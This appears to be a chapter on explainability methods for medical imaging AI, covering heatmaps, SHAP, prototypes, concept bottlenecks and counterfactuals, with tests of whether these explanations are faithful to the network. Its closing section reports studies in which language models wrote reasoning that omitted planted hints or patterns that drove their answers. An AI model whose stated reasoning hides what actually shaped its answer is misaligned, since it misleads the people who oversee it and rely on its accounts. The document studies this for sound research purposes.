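importance of a region = output for the whole image − output with the region covered

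For one photograph, the network's top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. This is direct evidence of what the network does with the altered photograph, but weaker evidence of what it does with the original. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. A lung scan with a grey square over it, for example, doesn't look like any real patient's scan. Occlusion also misses regions that can stand in for each other. If either of two white patches is enough for a high score, covering one at a time changes the score little, so both seem unimportant.

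LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, covers many regions at once. It first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies with random sets of segments greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …

Each s is 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is grey, and each c is the weight that LIME has to find. It chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

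Σ π × (network's output − g)², with π = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with that distance. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed only a few segments to have a weight, ten in their image example. The user sees the segments with the largest positive weights, with the rest of the image in grey.

LIME thus explains the simple formula, which approximates the network only near this image, and only as well as a sum can. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where it fails. If a network labels brownish photographs as "retro", no set of visible segments can explain the label. If the output depends on combinations of segments, a sum may fit badly even close to the original image. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, which would at least warn a doctor when the explanation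 is a poor approximation.

The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. A developer who knew nothing about neural networks could see from this that the accuracy figure was not a reliable guide to performance outside that collection.

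Greying out segments in random combinations raises the question of how to share the credit when two inputs work together. The economist Lloyd Shapley had solved a version of this problem for players who earn a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his rule to predictions under the name SHAP:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

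M is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs that excludes input i, and |S| is the size of that set. f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are available. The formula gives the average change in the output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a program estimates the risk of pneumonia from two inputs, a fever and a white patch on the X-ray. With neither piece of information, it returns 0.10, the average over all patients. It returns 0.21 with the fever alone, 0.50 with the patch alone and 0.91 with both. The two inputs can be added in either order.

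| Order | Added by the fever | Added by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11 | 0.91 − 0.21 = 0.70 |
| Patch first | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The doctor sees a bar of 0.26 for the fever and a longer bar of 0.55 for the patch. Together with the starting value of 0.10, they make 0.91. She can't see that 0.30 of the total arises only because the two findings occur together. Alone, the fever adds 0.11 and the patch 0.40, and the rule splits the remaining 0.30 equally. If the temperature reading proved unreliable and the program had to do without it, the output would fall by 0.41 to 0.50, rather than by the 0.26 shown. It would fall further if the patient turned out to have no fever, because the 0.50 is an average over patients with and without a fever.

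f(S) is hard to calculate because most programs can't run with an input missing. SHAP replaces the missing inputs with values from other patients and averages the outputs. The usual approximation treats the inputs as independent, so it may combine one patient's severe breathlessness with another's perfect oxygen level and include the program's output for a patient who could hardly exist. There can also be too many subsets to try. An image with 40 segments has about a trillion, so the software can try only a sample.

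Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among its inputs that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not shrink when the model changes so that the input matters more. Sundararajan and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients from different conditions, and the two methods can disagree. Take a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. The output is 1. The Shapley rule gives each number ½, because it averages over both orders of adding the numbers, and the number added second gets all the credit. Integrated gradients gives the first number 1 and the second number 0, because the first is smaller all along the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call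 a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Two heatmaps may therefore differ although neither contains an error, and a statement such as "this region contributed 0.3" is incomplete without the name of the method.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Instead of marking the patient's film, a program can show other films that resemble it. The starting point is the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final step. In CheXNet this list has 1,024 entries, the average of each feature map. The software stores the list for every film in a library, measures the distance from the new film's list to each of them, and displays the nearest films with their diagnoses:

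distance = √[(h₁ − h′₁)² + (h₂ − h′₂)² + …]

Here h is the new film's list and h′ is the list for a film in the library. Suppose the five library films nearest to the patient's film are four cases of confirmed pneumonia and one of heart failure. The doctor can compare them with her patient's film, and they also give her a very small track record for films that the network represents similarly. Using the network's own numbers to define the group is one answer to the reference-class problem.

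This answer is useful only if the films are alike in a way that matters for the diagnosis. They may instead be close because the same portable machine took all five. The display doesn't show which of the 1,024 numbers made them close, and the library may contain few patients like this one. The retrieved films also did not affect the prediction, since CheXNet would return 0.91 with an empty library.

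Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the comparison into the network instead. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns a fixed number of prototypes for each label, ten in their experiments with photographs of birds. Each prototype is a list of numbers that stands for a small image patch. The network compares each prototype with every cell of the new image's 7 by 7 grid and keeps only the best match:

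similarity = largest value, over all cells, of log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)]

d is the distance between the cell and the prototype, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher similarity. The score for each label is then a weighted sum of the similarities. During training, the developers move each prototype onto the nearest patch from a real training image with the same label, so that there is always a picture to show.

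A version for the radiograph might have ten prototypes for pneumonia and ten for its absence. Suppose the lower left lung has a similarity of 3.9 to a patch from a training film with pneumonia, and the part of the film that best matches a patch of clear lung has a similarity of 1.4. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 for a prototype of the same label and −0.5 for any other. With those weights, the first match adds 3.9 to the pneumonia score and the second subtracts 0.7. The doctor sees each part of her film beside the patch it matched, along with the numbers. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2025 paper on chest X-rays, describes such an explanation as "part of the forward pass", the calculation that produces the prediction.

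A built-in explanation can tell the doctor very little even though it is part of the calculation. She still has to guess what the two patches have in common, because a prototype doesn't reveal whether colour, texture or shape made the match, as the survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes. The crop on the screen may also be much smaller than the area that influenced the match, according to *Keep the Faith* (2023), for the same reason that a Grad-CAM cell depends on more than its own square. In one of that paper's networks, the prototypes for each label seemed to have become near copies of one another, yet the network's balanced accuracy was 79.8 per cent.

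The method needed a further change for chest films, because an enlarged heart fills much of the image while a nodule fills only a few pixels. The network XProtoNet therefore lets the matched area vary in size. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that XProtoNet outperformed the leading models of its time on the NIH films, which CheXNet also used. Building the explanation into the network did not reduce accuracy, at least in that test.

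### Findings first, then the diagnosis

Radiologists explain a diagnosis by naming findings, and a concept bottleneck model has the same structure. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

prediction = f(g(x))

The network g turns the image x into scores for named findings, and f calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 36,369 knee X-rays to grade arthritis from ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, that radiologists had already graded. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that score and get a new prediction at once, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

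The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees, where the typical error was 0.418 on a four-grade scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy in identifying 200 species of birds, where the best bottleneck model was wrong on 19.9 per cent of photographs and the ordinary network on 17.5 per cent. The loss of accuracy probably depends on whether the list of findings contains everything needed for the diagnosis.

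Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, apply the idea to films like the one in the opening example. Their model scores 11 findings and derives six labels, including pneumonia. A radiologist decided in advance which diseases could produce which findings. The model then calculates how likely each finding would be under each combination of diseases:

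P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

λ is the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed diseases, and there is one η for each disease present, the chance that it produces the finding. Bayes' rule then turns this round to give the chance of each disease from the findings. Suppose λ is 0.05 for consolidation, which means lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, and η is 0.6 for pneumonia. Consolidation then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 62 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 5 per cent of patients without it. If one film in ten shows pneumonia and no other disease could be responsible, a film with definite consolidation has a 58 per cent chance of showing pneumonia.

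A doctor can check every step of that, including whether she sees the consolidation. The model's average AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a network that predicted the label directly from the film, though that network may have been weak. The list of findings is a bigger concern because it includes "infection" and "pneumonitis", and "pneumonia because of infection" is barely an explanation. Software also extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, so the model may partly have learned which words radiologists use together.

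Findings can also be accurate without improving the prediction. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a lung nodule is cancerous from its size and eight attributes that radiologists use. The model's AUC was 0.86, but size alone separated cancerous from benign nodules about equally well. A doctor might think the prediction was based on all eight attributes when it depended mostly on size.

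In all these models g remains an opaque network, so "consolidation: 0.88" is as unexplained as "pneumonia: 0.91", but a doctor can often check the consolidation score by looking at the image. Changing a finding changes only the model's output. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model grade arthritis although removing the swelling would not cure the joint.

A post-hoc version works for networks without a bottleneck. Developers collect images with and without a feature, such as a spiky nodule edge, and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. They then calculate the share of cases in which moving in that direction raises the cancer score (*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*). The result describes a whole class of images, so it is more useful to a hospital choosing a program than to a doctor assessing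 one patient.

### Images that would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For an image, the computer searches for a new image x′ that makes the following sum small:

[f(x′) − target]² + λ × distance(x, x′)

f is the classifier, the target is the desired output, for instance a pneumonia score of 0.1, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. The doctor sees the original film, the altered one and often the difference between them.

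Taken literally, this recipe usually produces an adversarial example, a film with tiny scattered changes that no doctor could interpret. The search must therefore also require x′ to look like a real film. Developers do this with a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic scans. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, trained a generator to turn scans of diseased patients into plausible healthy ones and used the difference between the two scans to mark the abnormality.

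The generator makes the image readable but adds a new source of error. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier, a bias in the generator or a flaw in the search. Suppose the altered film has a clear lower left lung and a slightly smaller heart. The doctor can't tell from the two films whether the classifier responds to heart size or the generator has learned that people with clear lungs tend to have smaller hearts.

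Counterfactual images can also be defined without reference to a classifier. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, define the task as showing how a patient would have looked in a hypothetical situation. Developers can then run a classifier on these images. If its score changes when only an irrelevant feature has changed, the classifier relies on a shortcut. Xing and colleagues report that their images can both reveal and reduce this problem. This use tests the model, but as an explanation for one patient, the altered image would show what healthy lungs might look like, which the doctor already knows.

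### Written explanations

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each from a probability that depends on everything before it:

P(next word | image, instructions, words so far)

Some models accept images as well as text, so the same model can name a disease and explain its answer. If it writes "pneumonia" before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced that answer, and the model generates them with the answer as part of its input. If it writes the reasons first, the answer may depend on them, but the model still has the image as input and can reach the answer from it in a way that the text doesn't mention. In either case, the explanation comes from the network that made the prediction, so it could draw on the same internal calculations, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

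Other systems use a separate language model to write the explanation. CheXNet analyses the radiograph and returns "pneumonia, 0.91". The software then prompts the language model to explain this result, perhaps giving it the radiograph too. The doctor might read that the lower left lung has a white area with hazy edges, which together with the fever suggests a bacterial infection.

None of that comes from CheXNet. The language model received only CheXNet's answer, not the feature maps, the weights or the total z, so it could only write a rationale to fit that answer. Two networks could both return 0.91 for this film, one because of the white area and the other because of the metal token in the corner. The language model would receive the same input in both cases, so nothing in its text could depend on which network made the prediction. If the software had passed on "no pneumonia", the model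 could have written an equally fluent paragraph about why the haze was harmless.

Training the two networks together doesn't by itself change this. Murtaza describes a design in which one network predicts while another learns to write explanations, and classes it as interpretable from the start. But the text would still fail the check for a built-in explanation, because deleting it wouldn't change the prediction. Giving the language model a heatmap or a list of SHAP values helps somewhat, because its text can then contain information about the prediction, though no more than the heatmap or list does.

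A rationale may still be worth reading, since it can point the doctor to something she overlooked. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends judging such text separately for clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness to the prediction. A paragraph written by a separate language model can do well on the first three, but the model has only the answer to work from when explaining how the prediction was made.

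### Methods in use

Heatmaps are the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, found in a search that ended in November 2025. Many of the studies tried several methods.

| Method | Studies | Relation to the prediction |
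|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 20 | Post-hoc |
| SHAP | 9 | Post-hoc |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | Post-hoc |
| LIME | 6 | Post-hoc |
| Plain gradient | 5 | Post-hoc |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | Post-hoc |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | Post-hoc |
| Occlusion | 2 | Post-hoc |
| ProtoPNet | 2 | Built-in |
| Concept bottleneck | 2 | Built-in |

Their list of 33 methods includes neither retrieved cases nor text from a language model. Language models that write about medical images are recent, and reviews of published studies lag behind the tools doctors can already try.

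The balance is similar in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, examined 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024: 305 used only post-hoc methods, 21 used models that people could interpret directly, and 45 combined the two. More than half of the post-hoc studies produced visualisations. One reason post-hoc methods are more common is that a developer can add Grad-CAM to a finished network without retraining it, whereas a concept model needs findings labelled in advance and a prototype network needs a different design from the start.

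Both reviews count research papers, so neither shows how many hospitals display a heatmap beside a result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes heatmaps as the most widely used method in radiology and says that post-hoc methods prevail in practice because most of the programs in use are opaque. Only 45 of the 371 cancer studies reported connecting their model to a system that supports doctors' decisions, and few of those systems reached clinical use.

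## Tests of whether explanations show what the network used

A network with seven million weights doesn't record what it used to reach an output of 0.91, so researchers can't directly check whether a heatmap is right to highlight the lower left lung. Instead, they test explanation methods indirectly. Some damage the network and check whether the heatmap changes. Others compare the heatmap with an outline drawn by a radiologist, or train a network to depend on a feature they have chosen and check whether the heatmap highlights it. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

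### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known test in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to label everyday photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. By the end the network could recognise nothing, so a heatmap that reflected what it had learned should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the layers, still produced a crisp outline of the object after the upper layers had become random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in any image without any training, so they could look sensible whatever the network did.

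In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the test on eight heatmap methods using chest X-rays. A method passed if its heatmap from the fully randomised network resembled the original heatmap no more than the heatmaps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Five of the eight failed on X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around the lung, and two failed on X-rays for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, as did guided backpropagation, which had done badly in 2018. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the cut-off and on how many layers are random when the heatmaps are compared.

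Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, because a program that coloured each film at random, with a new pattern for every set of weights, would also pass.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice on the same films, and the two networks' heatmaps often looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 for pneumothorax and the best method scored 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. The heatmaps could still be right, because two networks can reach similar accuracy by relying on different things. But after a software update, a doctor could see the heatmap highlight a different area even though her patient's film and diagnosis hadn't changed.

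### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Many medical papers present a heatmap as if it showed where the disease is. Arun and colleagues tested that use by comparing heatmaps with areas that experts had marked. A map scores 1 if it ranks every pixel of the diseased area above every other pixel. They also compared the heatmaps with networks trained specifically to locate disease, and with a single patch used for every patient. The patch was the average of all the marked areas in the other films.

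| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same fixed patch on every film | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumonia, the fixed patch did better than seven of the eight methods, although it contained no information about the patient. The exception was XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. XRAI's maps best matched the experts' marks, but it failed the randomisation test on both sets of films, which means its maps depended too little on what the network had learned. For two of the smoothed methods, heatmaps from a randomised network located pneumonia better than those from the trained one.

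Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a set of films as the reference, and three others outlined them for comparison. Pneumonia was not among the ten because doctors diagnose it from the whole patient rather than the film alone. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6 per cent worse than the comparison radiologists', and the hottest point on its heat map fell inside the reference outline 29.4 per cent less often than the point they chose.

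The averages combine very different results for different findings. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 per cent worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation it was 56 per cent better, probably because radiologists disagree about where a hazy area ends. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.97), but the heatmap's hottest point lay on the device in only 36 per cent of the films. These figures include only films on which the network correctly detected the finding, so they can't show whether a misplaced heatmap would warn a doctor of a mistake.

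Heatmaps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. A well-placed patch is therefore somewhat less informative than it seems, since a doctor who has already seen a score of 0.91 can expect one. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes the team as concluding that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

All these comparisons measure plausibility. If a heatmap misses the disease, it may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. A heatmap that showed the network relying on the metal token would get the worst possible score, yet it might be the most useful in the collection. For a doctor who only wants to know where to look, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to find the abnormality.

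### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Faithfulness is easier to judge when researchers decide in advance what a network will rely on. Adebayo and different colleagues did this in 2022 in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal to the images with one label. The signal was a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and the networks learned to use it because it predicted the label. The team then tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training images on these networks and on networks trained without the signal.

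Explanations could reveal that a network relied on the signal when the signal was visible and the tester knew what it was. They were much less useful to someone who didn't know what to look for. On ordinary images without the signal, explanations for a network that relied on it could look much like those for a sound network, and the blur was especially hard to detect. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the signal for networks that didn't use it.

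A doctor is usually like the tester who doesn't know about the token. If she had suspected it, she could have asked the developer about it before the hospital bought the program.

### A theorem about adding up contributions

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved in 2024 that some of this difficulty is mathematical. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the model's output minus its baseline output. It is linear if each input's contribution to the sum of two models equals the sum of its contributions to each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their inventors presented as advantages.

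The theorem also assumes that the model could be almost any function, so that its behaviour close to the patient's film places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition. Suppose someone uses the contributions to decide between two claims about the model near this film, for instance that making a region slightly whiter would raise the pneumonia score or that it would lower it. In the worst case, any rule for deciding satisfies

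sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising that the first claim is true and specificity is the chance of recognising that it is false. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the contributions may be no better than a coin.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the input is the whiteness of the lower left lung, and the output is 0.02 for a black baseline and 0.91 for the patient. By completeness, the input's contribution must be 0.89. One model's output might rise steadily to 0.91 and keep rising if the lung became whiter. Another's might reach 0.95 at a slightly lower whiteness and be falling by the time it reaches 0.91. The contribution is 0.89 in both models, although a slightly whiter lung would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

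The theorem rules out a general guarantee that users can infer this kind of behaviour from SHAP or integrated gradients. It doesn't show that networks trained on X-rays usually behave like the model in the example. It also doesn't cover heatmaps of plain gradients, because these aren't complete. The sign of a plain gradient does answer the question about a slightly whiter lung, but it doesn't answer many other questions a doctor might have.

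Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that would settle it. For instance, a developer can find out whether the token affected the score by painting it out and running the model again. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require interpreting a colour scale.

### How explanations exposed COVID-19 shortcuts

The best case for explanations comes from the first year of the pandemic, when research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many groups had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).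 The networks were almost perfect on new X-rays from the same sources, but their AUC fell below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals.

After that drop showed that something was wrong, explanations helped to identify the problem. As Abgrall and colleagues recount, the team used heatmaps and a generative network that altered films to bring out the features separating the two classes. Both pointed to features such as the letter marking the patient's right or left side and the patient's position. The team then edited films, for example by swapping their markers, and measured how the scores changed. These edits provided the evidence that the networks used the features the explanations had highlighted.

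This was a success, and an accuracy figure alone could not have identified the markers. Afroogh and colleagues, who reject post-hoc explanation as a basis for users' trust, accept that the same tools are useful for debugging. But DeGrave and his colleagues had advantages that a doctor lacks. They knew that the films came from different hospitals, so markers were an obvious thing to check for. They could also run the network as often as they liked and look for patterns across many films.

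The number of films matters more than it might seem. Suppose that heatmaps highlight the marker on 20 per cent of films when a network relies on it and on 5 per cent when it doesn't. A developer who looks at 100 films can expect about 20 highlighted markers from the faulty network and 5 from the sound one, and will rarely confuse them. A doctor sees one heatmap. If she began with an even chance that the network was faulty, a heatmap without a highlighted marker lowers that chance only to 46 per cent:

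0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46

A heatmap that highlighted a marker would raise it to 80 per cent, but four out of five heatmaps from the faulty network would not highlight one.

The developer and the doctor also need different things from an explanation. If it highlights a marker that the network didn't use, the developer wastes an afternoon. The doctor has to decide whether to give antibiotics, and even a correct warning that the network used the marker doesn't give her a diagnosis, because the network may still be right about this patient.

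### Larger networks and newer tests

These early tests mostly used networks that are small by current standards. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks produce better heatmaps. It compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights, using five explanation methods on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. In 90 comparisons within families of similar networks, the largest network had the best-placed heatmaps in 11, a smaller network matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in 48.

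One of their scores is the share of a heatmap's hottest pixels that fall inside an expert's outline, counting the hottest 1,000 if the outline contains 1,000 pixels. Pixels picked at random would score, on average, the share of the image that the outline covers, so the results are easy to compare with chance.

| Images | Networks' AUC | Expected by chance | Heatmaps' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 30% | 29–46% |
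| COVID-19 films | 0.98–1.00 | 18% | 20–38% |
| Pneumothorax films | 0.77–0.87 | 1.4% | 1–3% |

The networks detected pneumothorax fairly well, but the hottest pixels matched its tiny outlines hardly better than random pixels did. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlines, but they acknowledge that small errors also matter more when the outlines are small.

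A network that detects pneumothorax may be relying on the drain that doctors put in the chest to treat it, which is visible on the film. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network trained on the NIH films had an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax when patients with the disease had a drain and 0.77 when they didn't. It therefore did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The team found this by sorting films into the two groups and measuring performance in each, without needing a heatmap.

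Cedro and Chlebus also repeated the randomisation test on the pet photographs. First training a network on a large, general collection of images made its heatmaps depend much more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently improve their placement. Faithfulness and agreement with experts can therefore improve separately, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other. Their largest network is much smaller than today's general-purpose models, so we can't tell from this study what happens at that scale.

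*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* is more encouraging. A radiologist rated heatmaps for 150 three-dimensional scans without knowing which network had produced them. Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network marked a correct slice in 37 scans and the core of the lesion in none. Maps from a newer network built on DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, were better, but they showed the network's attention weights instead of Grad-CAM scores. The improvement may therefore have come from either the network or the explanation method. It also rests on the judgement of one radiologist.

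### When explanation methods disagree

A doctor who can choose between several explanations of one prediction needs to know whether the choice matters. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared five versions of common explanation methods on three networks. It used 2,847 small patches from microscope images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, on which pathologists had marked the cancer.

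The ranking of the methods depended on the test. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the pathologists. On the most accurate network, the overlap between its highlighted area and theirs was 52 per cent of the total area that either covered, compared with 46 per cent for SHAP and 38 per cent for Grad-CAM. SHAP did best on a deletion test of faithfulness, which replaces the most important pixels step by step and measures how far the predicted probability of cancer falls. The average fall was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM.

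SHAP's good result is consistent with Bilodeau's theorem, because the theorem concerns the worst case near one image, while the deletion test measured the average effect of removing many pixels from real images on three networks. Like occlusion, the test has the weakness of giving the network unnatural images. SHAP is also slow, taking 14.2 seconds per patch compared with 0.06 for Grad-CAM++. It would need more than 39 hours to explain a slide with 10,000 patches.

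The methods partly agreed, with overlap between pairs ranging from 0.52 to 0.71 on the Dice scale, where 1 means identical areas. At 0.52, two highlighted areas of equal size share about half their area. Costa da Silva proposes that regions where at least two of the better-matching methods agree could count as high-confidence explanations. Agreement gives some reassurance, but two methods can agree because both respond to the same striking shapes in the image, as guided backpropagation did after everything the network had learned was erased.

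A bigger limitation for doctors is that Costa da Silva compared heatmaps with pathologists' marks only for patches that the networks had correctly identified as cancer, so the comparison can't show whether heatmaps look worse when a prediction is wrong. He also found that networks with higher AUCs had better-placed heatmaps, with a correlation of 0.81, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks use genuine signs of cancer. But there were only three networks, so the correlation rests on three AUC values.

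Researchers also haven't agreed on how to combine these results. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a framework for medical devices that gives separate scores for plausibility, fidelity, and how consistent explanations are for similar inputs. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) still describes a critical lack of validated automatic measures.

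### The right region, but what was there?

Even if a heatmap passes every test so far and correctly shows that the network relied on the lower left lung, it doesn't show what the network detected there. Grad-CAM adds up 1,024 weighted feature maps and keeps only one number for each cell of the grid, which removes the information about which pattern produced the heat. If one network responds to hazy lung tissue with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another responds to the edge of a chest drain in the same cell with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1, the cell gets a heat of 2 in both cases and the doctor sees the same patch.

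Radiologists fill this gap with their own interpretations, which differ. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists the regions that a lung cancer program had relied on in 20 CT scans and asked them to describe what was there. The radiologists agreed on a basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 regions. That was a strict standard, and average agreement ranged from 50 to 72 per cent, depending on the group of cases.

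The program had wrongly classified three of the harmless cases as malignant. Most of the radiologists labelled the highlighted areas in those cases as nodules, and they used several words associated with cancer significantly more often than for the harmless cases that the program classified correctly. The highlighted areas gave them no clear reason to reject the program's answer. The program probably made these errors because the areas resembled cancer, in which case a perfectly faithful heatmap would have highlighted the same areas.

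A framework that Savage, Sulam and colleagues published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to the summary in *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, it requires an explanation to be technically robust, suit the person using it and match the clinical task. Robustness comes first and includes sanity checks like Adebayo's. It also includes stating whether a highlighted region is sufficient or necessary for the prediction. A white patch is sufficient if the network still predicts pneumonia from that patch alone, and necessary if removing the patch changes the prediction.

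When either of two white patches is enough for a high score, the network's prediction could stay the same without one of them. A doctor who has decided that one patch is only a fold of skin needs to know this, but most heatmaps don't show it.

The best explanation for a task may not be a heatmap. The framework suggests outlines or boxes for a biopsy, where the doctor has to find the right spot, and measurements for staging a disease by size. Estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray depends on many bones at once, so comparable images are more useful than a hot spot. These suggestions are sensible ways to help doctors with their next step, but they don't necessarily show what the network used. For example, an accurate box around a tumour can guide a needle without showing why the network called the tumour malignant.

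### What written reasoning leaves out

Unlike a heatmap, a language model's explanation can include words for what was seen, such as "consolidation" or "chest drain", but these may not be what the model based its answer on. To test whether the stated reasons are faithful, researchers plant something that affects the answer and check whether the text mentions it, much as Adebayo tested for shortcuts.

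In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and this and similar tricks lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for their wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that the planted pattern favoured, and only one mentioned the pattern.

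Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers hoped that this text would be more revealing. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions, and a doctor can't assume that a detailed explanation shows what the model used.

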